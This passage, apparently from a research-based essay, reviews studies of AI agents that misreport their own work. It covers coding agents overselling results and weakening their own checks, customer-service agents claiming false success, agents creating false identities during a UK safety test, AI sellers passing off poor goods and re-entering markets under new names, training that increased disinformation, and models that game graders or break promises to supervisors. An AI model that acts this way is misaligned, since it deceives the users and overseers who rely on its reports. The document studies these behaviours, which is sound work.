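He attributes the behaviour to poor grading in reinforcement learning. If a grader can't easily tell thorough work from incomplete work, a model can score well by skipping the parts most likely to fail visibly and not mentioning it. This is the case in the earlier training example where $d$ is small. His explanation would account for the kinds of task on which he saw the behaviour, but he inferred it from how the models acted and did not test it by changing their training.

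Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a jumble of drives and habits that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. He does not think it comes from coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, but he still considers it dangerous, because people may soon have AI systems do safety research that nobody can easily check.

Some readers thought this was too mild. They argued that the examples don't show the motives are a jumble, because a model might behave the same way if it were trying to do whatever would have earned reward in training. Others worried more about ability. A model may honestly try to solve a hard research problem, fail, and produce an answer that convinces both its users and itself, and stopping it from overselling would not help with that. Greenblatt himself says he often could not tell misalignment from a lack of skill.

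Much of this account rests on one researcher's experience with two models. He also drew on what other people had told him, including some who found these problems less severe in OpenAI's Codex, but he did not count how often the problems occurred. He acknowledged that his unusual way of using the models probably made the problems more common and easier to see. He gave a 70% chance that they would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these two, but he expected similar behaviour to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

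### Overselling in real programming sessions

Greenblatt's essay led Transluce to look for the same behaviour in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from the lab's own work, and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with their agents. Claude Opus 5 judged each session using the written guide. If it called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued the other side and decided whether to overturn the verdict. A severe case had to be either flagrant, such as inventing test results, or seriously harmful, such as releasing untested code to real users.

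The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own 3,627 sessions. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Agents also weakened a check on their own work without permission in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.7% of Transluce's.

The 34.7% figure includes many small faults. For example, one agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. The agent had written the link itself, so it had good reason to think it was there, and the user could check at a glance. Under the guide, a false claim also counts even if the agent later corrects it. The 1.8% figure, about 86 sessions, is a better measure of how often agents seriously mislead people, but it applies only to SWE-chat. The severe rate for the two sets together is about 1%.

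These rates could also be too low. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to search a whole session for something that isn't there. For the same reason, the lab didn't try to measure laziness. The study also doesn't explain why its own sessions had so much less overselling, though the tasks, instructions or models may have differed. Opus 4.6 accounted for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling, so the rate for those public sessions mostly reflects one model.

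In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding-agent sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The model found 16,118 such episodes, 22.6% of which involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by declaring success too early. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

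Complaints became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them concerned misreporting. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreport more often, since other faults may have declined faster. A bigger problem is that developers can object only to the false claims they notice, so the data leaves out failures that agents hid successfully. The study includes 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, so it isn't fully independent of Transluce's.

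### False success when the outcome is known

Simulated tasks avoid this difficulty, since a program can check what really happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations, in which agents from eight model families changed flights, handled returns and fixed phone problems. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. They claimed success in 616 of these failures (36%, or about 6% of all conversations), admitted the problem or handed it over in 753 (44%), and gave an unclear final message in the other 361.

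The share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. A model like this may "believe" its report in some sense, which makes honest error, overstatement and falsification hard to tell apart even when its reasoning is available. Advani's labels can't distinguish them either, because they come from matching phrases in the final message and so record only what the agent claimed. The labels agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

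False claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The inequality predicts this drop when $d$ rises. But the telephone group had only 15 false claims, and the tasks differed in other ways, so Advani presents the connection as a hypothesis.

In a second test, agents used simulated apps for shopping, music and payments, and recorded at the end whether they had succeeded. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures. This figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o, and excludes agents that always recorded success or stopped without recording anything. Agents recorded success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. But they usually fail more often on hard tasks, so they could still make more false claims there overall, which would fit Greenblatt's observation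 that overselling is worse on hard tasks.

Advani also tested whether five language models could spot false success in the customer service conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 50%. No model scored above 65% under any of the instructions, even with a full description of what the agent should have done. The models gave too much weight to confident closing messages. When they compared false successes with honest failures, they usually rated the honest ones as more likely to have failed, although the agent had failed in both.

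If a judge like this supplied the reward in training, an agent would usually score worse for admitting a failure than for hiding it. This is an inference, since Advani didn't train any agents, but it shows how the incentive Greenblatt describes could arise without anyone intending it.

A simple program that looked for telltale words did much better. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best language model caught 13%. With $F=1$ and $K=5$, an agent would lose 3.6 on average for a false claim under the program but only 0.65 under the language model, so it would gain by concealing a failure only under the language model. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, so an owner who punished every flagged agent would punish many honest ones. Agents could also learn different wording. When Advani rewrote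 honest admissions in a confident style, both the program and the language models changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

### Measuring apparent success in research

Research tasks seldom come with a database that shows whether the work is finished. Evaluators can instead score the same work twice, first on what a user would normally see and then with a thorough check that would be too slow for everyday use. If readers accept 85 of an agent's 100 research reports but repeating the work confirms only 60, the gap of 25 measures how much of the agent's success was only apparent. This measure depends on the quality of the thorough check, so it is hardest to apply to the most difficult research.

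*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applies a simpler check to review work, including reviews of mathematical proofs. The agents had to read a set of files, and the researchers could see which ones they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or failing to mention the gap. Misleading reports therefore appeared in at least 40% of all runs.

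The runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss faults the researchers had planted in the files, so the unread material mattered. But the misleading category combines false claims with omissions, and an agent that doesn't mention a skipped file might have lost track of it. Checking which files an agent opened can also miss some overclaiming, because an agent can read a file without reviewing it properly.

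### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

These studies concern agents that mislead the people they work for. In late July 2026, agents also tried to mislead outsiders during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, across 10 of 122 runs, that agents directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the behaviour included creating false identities without being asked. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

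The conditions make it hard to say how often this would happen in normal use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, deliberately given them internet access, and not explicitly told them what was off limits. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, also leaves it unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Someone who thinks everyone involved is part of an exercise may use a false name without meaning to deceive any real person.

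The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The team learned of it from network evidence rather than from anything the agents reported, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

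## Reputation scores in markets of AI agents

An agent that misreports its own work can still get a bad reputation if its customers share their experiences, as eBay buyers do when they rate sellers.

Human sellers with good reputation scores can charge more. Paul Resnick and three colleagues tested this in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) with an established seller of vintage postcards. He sold matched batches of cards under his own well-rated name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more for cards sold under the established name. Since the same man sold similar cards under all the names, the difference almost certainly came from the established name's history. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers paid new sellers.

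### How a score changes

A moving average is one of the simplest scores:

$$\text{new score}=\lambda\times\text{old score}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{latest result}.$$

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, an agent with a score of 0.80 drops to $0.9\times0.80=0.72$ after a failure and rises to 0.82 after a success. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the same failure halves the score to 0.40.

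A high $\lambda$ averages out luck. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will typically have a score within about 9 percentage points of 80% if $\lambda$ is 0.9, and within about 23 points if $\lambda$ is 0.5. But a high $\lambda$ also makes the score react slowly when an agent changes. Suppose a seller with a perfect score of 1 starts cheating everyone, and buyers avoid any seller whose score is below 0.70. With $\lambda=0.9$, the score falls to 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.66, so the seller can cheat four buyers. With $\lambda=0.5$, it can cheat only one, but an honest seller also loses all its customers after a single accident.

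A beta estimate uses counts of good and bad results instead. A common version starts every agent with one imaginary result of each kind, so the score is the number of good results plus 1, divided by the total number of results plus 2. An agent with 8 good results and 2 bad ones scores $9/12=0.75$, and another failure lowers this to $9/13\approx0.69$. If the agent had 800 good results and 200 bad ones, another failure would lower its score by less than 0.001. With the moving average, a failure lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.72 however long the record is.

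Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, combined the two methods in a simulated labour market. They multiplied an agent's old counts by $\lambda$ before adding each new result. If $r$ is the remaining weight of good results and $s$ that of bad ones, the score is

$$\frac{r+Wa}{r+s+W}.$$

Here $a$ is the typical recent result for that kind of work, and $W$ sets how much $a$ counts. An agent with no history starts at $a$. With $\lambda=0.85$, one of the values they used, a result from ten jobs ago has about a fifth of the weight of the latest one, and the agent's whole history never has more weight than about seven new results.

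### How sellers get around a score

A bad rating hurts a seller only by reducing later sales, so it doesn't hurt a seller who is about to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left. Some of those sellers may have cheated buyers before leaving, but others may have left because their business was already failing, so the rise may not be due to cheating alone.

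If everyone knows when the market will close, buyers expect a seller to cheat in the last round, whatever the seller has done before. Honesty in the second-to-last round therefore earns the seller nothing, so buyers expect cheating there too. The same reasoning can extend back to the first round.

A seller with a bad score can also return under a new name. In Chiu and colleagues' formula, the seller benefits from this whenever their score is below $a$, the score of a newcomer. A market can discourage it by treating newcomers with suspicion, but this also hurts honest newcomers. The postcard seller, for example, earned less under his new names even though he was just as reliable.

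A seller can also build a good score on cheap sales and then cheat on an expensive one. If it makes 20 honest sales at $5 each and then one fraudulent sale at $500, 95% of its ratings can still be positive, although 83% of its revenue came from the fraud.

Scores can also become less useful without fraud. Chiu and colleagues cite *Reputation inflation* (2018), by Filippas, Horton and Golden, for the finding that ratings on online marketplaces tend to bunch near the top. If almost every agent has 4.9 stars out of 5, a client learns little from that score.

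### AI sellers that can lie about quality

Lei and colleagues tested whether AI sellers would exploit such weaknesses. In their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version of the market five times. Sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and the platform fixed the prices. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

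| What the seller does | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a good item as good | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Sells a poor item as poor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sells a poor item as good | 2 | 8 | 6 | −4 |

Each seller could spend 18 on production per round, enough for four good items or nine poor ones. Four good items sold honestly earned 16, while nine poor ones sold as good would have earned 54.

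The researchers also interviewed each seller about its plans in every round and kept the interviews out of the seller's memory. Each question covered one weakness of reputation systems and offered two answers, one of which exploited the weakness.

| Weakness | Exploitative answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell poor goods in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Take a new identity to erase bad reviews | 63.4% |
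| Initial window | Sell poor goods before buyers have any history to check | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to gain a high score quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat while recent ratings are still hidden | 16.2% |

These rates measure stated intent, mostly in imagined situations. For the exit question, sellers had to suppose that the market was about to close and their reputations would be deleted. For the re-entry question, they were told they had many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not they had any. The question about price cuts described something that sellers in this market couldn't do and that honest newcomers often do in other markets.

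The sellers' actual behaviour was less extreme. About 26% of their listings were poor items advertised as good. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, roughly once per seller. Themes related to deception became more common in their written reasoning in the last three rounds, which fits their answers about exit.

It's hard to credit the reputation system for this restraint, because the ratings had no effect on sales. Buyers had plenty of money and bought everything on offer, so a seller could have lied in every round without losing a customer. But the sellers' instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment can't show whether the sellers were protecting scores they wrongly thought were valuable or whether GPT-4o's training had made it somewhat reluctant to lie.

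### Adding warrants

In another version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a listing, which required a deposit of 8 for an item advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor item could pay 1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which left the seller with $8-2-8=-2$. If buyers challenge false claims with probability $p$, a seller who lies under a warrant earns $6-8p$ on average. This is less than the honest profit of 4 if $p$ is above one quarter.

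Honest sellers get their deposits back, so a warrant costs only liars money. Careful buyers would therefore trust claims of high quality that came with a warrant and reject those that didn't. Liars also lose their deposit in the same round as they lie, so the penalty deters cheating as well in the last round as in the first.

When warrants were available, the average number of counterfeit sales per run (poor items sold as good) fell from 45.8 to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sales of good items rose from 216 to 365. The sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and the buyers' total gain almost doubled, from 776 to 1,485.

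The number of counterfeits varied a lot between runs, so five runs per version give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The reputation-only market also had far more counterfeits in the interview study, where sellers listed an average of 131.6 per run. The direction of the effect is more credible, because Mehta and colleagues had already found in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025) that warrants reduced cheating by AI sellers who dealt with human buyers.

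Fear of losing a deposit can't fully explain the fall, though. Warrants were optional and buyers bought everything, so a seller could still offer a counterfeit without a warrant and keep the full profit of 6. Sellers may have expected buyers to avoid items without warrants, or they may have responded to the warnings about false advertising that came with the warrant rules.

Deception was also far lower when sellers could message each other, even without warrants. Sellers made only 7.4 to 9.8 counterfeit sales per run, compared with 45.8 in the first comparison. This was despite financial pressure from Lei and colleagues, who used the message channel to post news of higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. The messages and the pressure were introduced together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. The paper is also inconsistent about whether sellers in the first comparison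 could communicate.

Warrants reduced counterfeit sales from 7.4 to zero when fees rose and from 9.6 to 1.0 when a loan was due. They made little difference in the price war, where they reduced counterfeit sales from 9.8 to 8.0.

### Experts whose clients can't judge the work

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin found out what they had bought, but a client whose lawyer recommends a long trial may never learn whether a short letter would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods because the client has to take the expert's word for what is needed.

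Erlei and Meub simulated a market of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). Four experts and four clients traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a client had a small or a big problem, with equal probability. A minor treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while a major treatment cost 6 and solved both. A solution was worth 10 to the client. Experts announced their prices, and each client then either chose an expert or stayed out of the market and received 1.6.

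Clients who chose an expert had to accept whatever treatment and price the expert decided on. An expert could cheat in three ways:

- under-treatment, or giving the minor treatment for a big problem
- over-treatment, or giving the major treatment for a small problem
- overcharging, or billing for the major treatment after giving the minor one

Reputation in this market was private, because clients never saw each other's experiences. In half of the conditions, clients could recognise each expert and remember how their own earlier visits had turned out, while in the other half the experts' labels changed every round. Everyone knew that the market would close after round 16, so by the backward reasoning described earlier, reputation should have made no difference.

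The researchers also varied the experts' instructions. Default experts had no stated goal. Self-interested experts were told to maximise their own payoff, a third group to care only about fairness towards the client, and a fourth to maximise the joint payoff. Each combination ran in 15 markets.

The table compares the results with those of a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, which had human participants and nearly the same rules. Efficiency is 0% if everyone stays out of the market and 100% if every client gets the right treatment.

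| Experts | Under-treatment, no reputation | Under-treatment, reputation | Efficiency, no reputation | Efficiency, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 13% | 14% |
| AI, default | 99.8% | 86.7% | 47% | 78% |
| AI, self-interested | 100% | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| AI, told to be fair | 1.7% | 4.6% | 89% | 85% |
| AI, told to maximise joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 87% | 85% |

When the experts were self-interested, market income was about 9.75 per round with reputation and 15 without it. Honest treatment throughout would have produced 24. The clients bore the loss, with the four of them together earning 55 over the 16 rounds with reputation and 160 without it. They could have earned 102 by staying out of the market. When the experts were default agents, market income over the 16 rounds was higher with reputation, at 322 compared with 234, and the clients received the whole gain.

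The mix of problems may account for much of both differences, because the markets without reputation seem to have had a larger share of small problems. Self-interested experts gave practically every client the minor treatment, with or without reputation. If half of the problems are small, such a visit produces $0.5\times10-2=3$ on average for expert and client together, and the price only divides this amount between them. Four clients can therefore produce at most 12 per round on average, so an income of 15 is possible only if more than half of the problems were small.

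The same arithmetic casts doubt on the gain with default experts. When clients could recognise experts, more of them took part (88% compared with 77%) and under-treatment fell, but with an even mix of problems, these two changes would explain only about a third of the extra income.

Reputation had a more direct effect on experts told to be fair or to maximise the joint payoff, making them roughly 22 and 11 percentage points more likely, respectively, to choose the major treatment for a small problem. This may be because clients notice an unsolved problem but not an unnecessary treatment, so the major treatment is safer for an expert whom clients will remember. Ely and Välimäki's honest mechanic also did useless work to protect a reputation, but that work was the cheaper repair.

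This effect depended on what clients could observe. In other markets, clients could verify which treatment they had received, and experts had to charge the price of that treatment. In these markets, fair experts over-treated more often without reputation than with it.

Reputation reduced cheating more consistently among the people in the 2011 experiment than among the AI experts. Overcharging fell from 79% to 62%, and under-treatment also fell, as the table shows. When people could verify the treatment, reputation reduced under-treatment from 53% to 36% and raised efficiency from 34% to 46%. The comparison isn't exact, because human experts received 1.6 when they stayed out of the market, while AI experts received nothing.

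The AI clients gave experts little reason to protect their reputations, because they chose mostly by price and kept returning to cheap experts, even when they remembered being cheated and would have been better off staying away. In a typical round, an AI expert with any clients served about three of the four, while a human expert with any clients served about 1.5.

### Competing for jobs with a public score

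In the labour market that Chiu and colleagues built, a bad score always hurt an agent, because a formula compared the bids. An agent's true skill was hidden, but everyone could see its reputation, with a separate score for each type of work. In the standard version, the attractiveness of a bid depended on the agent's reputation $q$ and on $x$, its price as a share of the client's budget:

$$q^{0.6}\times x^{-0.4}.$$

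In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or give up that round's income to train in a skill. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 had to bid about 35% less than an agent with 0.8 to be equally attractive.

In a contest between eight language models, the model with the highest average reputation did not win the most work. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.36 stars out of 5 but took only 10.9% of the market, while GPT-5 averaged 2.80 stars and took 14.2%. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget.

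Agents adapted to how much clients cared about reputation. They bid much lower when the researchers made the formula depend mainly on price, and put more into training when it depended mainly on reputation. In another experiment, all the agents ran on GPT-5, but some had extra instructions to think about their own abilities, their rivals and their long-term plans. These agents lowered their bids from 93% of the budget to 62% as the weight on price rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

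Chiu and colleagues also tested how agents choose between types of work. Partway through the simulation, they swapped the budgets so that a badly paid type of work became well paid. Agents with the extra instructions moved 12.5 percentage points of their bids to the newly well-paid work, while those with a standard prompt moved 3.6 points. When established competitors won those jobs instead, the agents with the extra instructions went back to their old speciality. This makes sense in a market that scores each type of work separately, since a good reputation for one type doesn't help an agent win jobs of another.

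Reputation can also concentrate work among a few agents, because one AI agent can do many jobs at once. The researchers simulated 100 agents that acted at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get an equal share and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of work and 0.24 with 64 types. With more types of work, different agents could be the best-rated in different areas.

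None of these experiments tested whether agents turn down hard jobs to protect their scores, which a win rate can encourage. In the main experiments, agents also could not do careless or dishonest work, because the simulator calculated the quality of each job from the agent's hidden skill.

There is a theoretical reason to expect agents to refuse some jobs. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) treat damage to an agent's reputation as a downside it should consider before accepting a job. This gives the agent the same reason for caution as the human advisers who hold back good projects.

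### When a name no longer identifies an agent

A reputation is useful only if the agent that earned it resembles the one that will do the next job. That is usually a safe assumption with people, but the owner of an AI agent can replace the model behind it overnight, run a thousand copies of it, or register the same program under another name.

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 900 of its 1,000 jobs, and its owner switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 60% of the time. After 100 more jobs, the agent's overall success rate would still be about 87%. A moving average with $\lambda=0.85$ would, on average, fall from 0.90 to about 0.66 after just ten jobs. But because it depends mostly on the most recent jobs, it would also swing widely when the agent had not changed.

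An owner can easily manufacture a good record by copying an agent. If the owner registers 20 copies under 20 names and each copy succeeds 70% of the time, on average three or four of them will have perfect records after five jobs each. The owner can then close the other accounts, much as some developers test many variants of a model and publish only the best result.

The problem affects incentives as well as information. A copy that runs for one task and then shuts down is always in its last round. If it cares only about its own future, its reputation gives it no reason to be honest.

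One reply is that companies have the same problem and still keep reputations. Employees come and go, but the owners keep the name and the profits, so the owners have a reason to hire and supervise carefully. An AI agent's score could similarly belong to the person or firm that operates it. The operator would then lose business after a bad job even if the copy that did it no longer exists. This works only if operators can't easily change their names.

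Copying an agent can also make its reputation more informative. Two copies with the same model, instructions and tools are more alike than any two employees, so one copy's results are good evidence of how the other will perform. A shared record becomes misleading if the copies have different tools or instructions, because clients then see only an average of their results.

A warrant avoids much of the identity problem because the agent stands to lose a deposit rather than future income. A buyer can deal safely with an agent that has no history, or even one that will disappear tomorrow, as long as someone else holds the deposit. But the buyer must be able to show that the claim was false. In Erlei and Meub's market, a client who received an unnecessary major treatment would have seen only that the problem was solved, so they would have had no grounds for a challenge.

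Real markets for AI agents may already have these weaknesses. Chiu and colleagues describe several websites that appeared in early 2026 where agents look for paid work, including ClawGig, Dotblack and Clawlancer. New agents can join cheaply, the sites do little to verify them, and the reputation systems are still basic. Some agents can also pass jobs on to other agents, so the agent with the good score may not be the one that does the work. The description is good evidence that agents could easily return under a new name, but it includes no figures on how often they change names or models.

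## Whether agents come to pursue the record itself

A human seller protects a reputation because it brings later sales. An AI agent can behave the same way without having that purpose, and people who see only its record can't tell whether it has one. There are at least three possible explanations for the agent's behaviour.

The agent may have learned habits that happened to score well in training. It may instead be reward-seeking, choosing actions because it expects the grader to score them well, which requires some idea of what a grader is and what it rewards. Or it may be fitness-seeking, choosing actions because they make it, or its way of behaving, more likely to be reinforced, kept or deployed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) treats reward-seeking as one variety of fitness-seeking. Another variety is wanting to stay in use whatever the score, which the table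 compares with learned habits and reward-seeking.

| Explanation | No grader | Grader and user disagree | A good score leads to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | Carries on as in training | Does what earned reward in training, whatever this grader rewards | Carries on as before |
| Reward-seeking | Hard to predict | Sides with the grader | Takes the good score |
| Seeking to stay in use | Does whatever will keep it in use | Sides with whoever decides whether to keep it | Does badly on purpose |

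The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the legal agent's owner will retire it after its hundredth win, because 100 winning files are enough to train a cheaper successor. After 99 wins, an agent that wants to stay in use has a reason to lose the next case. The other two agents would try to win it.

A reward-seeker without a grader is hard to predict because it has lost its target. Redwood Research suggests that it might act as if it could still be in training, or fall back on other motives. All three explanations may also apply to the same model, or its behaviour may differ between settings. For example, it might focus on the user in conversation and on the grader when writing code.

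### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected to the assumption that training on rewards produces an agent that wants rewards. His argument depends on how the training works. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model's weights $\theta$ after it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

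The last part, beginning with $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward $R$ and a fixed step size $\eta$ only determine how far to move them. If the legal agent prepares a case carefully and wins, the update strengthens careful preparation. The formula does not require the agent to think about the reward, let alone value it.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. One of his examples is getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any. A legal agent like this would rather have a false win entered in its record than win a case that nobody records. An agent that had only learned to prepare cases well would not have this preference.

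The objection is compatible with a lot of cheating, since an agent that writes the expected test answers into its program may be repeating a trick that worked before. Turner later added that his essay concerns "model-free" methods like the one above, in which the agent doesn't plan by predicting rewards. An agent that compared its options by their predicted reward would be aiming at reward by design.

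### Learning to mislead an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows how training on approval can increase deception even when a model is never explicitly taught about its judges. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each text and chose the one they preferred.

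In the simpler training method, the researchers kept the version that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to produce it. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts about both versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful. They then used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content in the models' texts about products, candidates and events not seen in training.

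The table shows some of the results for text feedback. The second column is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model and task | Preferred to untrained version | Content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation of the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
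| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even though its posts became more popular.

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In each of the first two pairs, the two figures come from different trained models. The increase in sales comes from a model trained with the simpler method, and the increase in deceptive marketing comes from one trained with text feedback. The gain in votes comes from Llama, and the accompanying increase in disinformation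 comes from Qwen.

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is also weak evidence. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. About 49 in 1,024 posts were misleading, up from 17, and the result was similar in all three checks. In one of the study's examples, a trained model changed the death toll in a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

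Real customers might notice a false claim and punish it, but a simulated audience can't look anything up. El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, but the test doesn't show that false claims caused it. The harms also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When the descriptions gave age, education and income instead of a biography, training still made the models more persuasive and increased misrepresentation and populist language. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

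On average, the two training methods had similar effects on misconduct, even though only text feedback taught the model to predict its judges. So a model may learn to mislead its audience without learning much about them, which fits the habit explanation.

### Why training might favour agents that model the grader

The formula also allows reward-seeking to develop, because it strengthens whatever reasoning came before a high score, and that reasoning may have included a guess about what the grader would reward.

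Suppose an agent is trained on 100 kinds of task, and the grader rewards what the user wants on 90 of them and something else on the other 10. An agent that always serves the user earns the reward on 90. One that works out what the grader rewards, and is right 95% of the time, earns it on about 95. An agent could also learn a separate trick for each of the 10 flawed tasks, but those tricks would not help on an unfamiliar task, whereas working out what the grader rewards would.

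Improving the grader removes this advantage but may not remove the reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, an agent that predicts the grader perfectly scores the same as one that cares about the user, so training does not favour either.

Some models reason about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. Monitoring of that model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.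 This result is the most informative because it suggests that the model was using what it knew about the grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and observing whether its behaviour followed. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression or a longer loop. The experiment had three steps:

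1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to compact expressions, while users preferred loops. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, never what an AI model did about it, so the model couldn't simply copy an example.
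3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used compact expressions.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions instead, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. They also found that changing beliefs about only one party didn't work, because models tended to assume that the others shared its preference. Setting the grader against the users avoids this problem. If $R$ is the share of solutions that use compact expressions, the measure is

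$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants compact, users want loops})-R(\text{grader wants loops, users want compact}).$$

A positive gap means that the grader influences the model more than the users do, and a negative gap means the reverse. A gap of zero, which the habit explanation predicts, means that they have equal influence. For most comparisons the researchers calculated the gap from log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, so that an effect would still show when the model almost always or almost never used a style.

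To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right party in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's preference for the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional European law grew during the run. Its preferences within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The results varied between tests, though, and on one that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the preference for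 the grader over users probably fell.

In a separate test of honesty, the model needed a particular tool to finish a programming task, but it could get the necessary access only by promising its supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

| Saved copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
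|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

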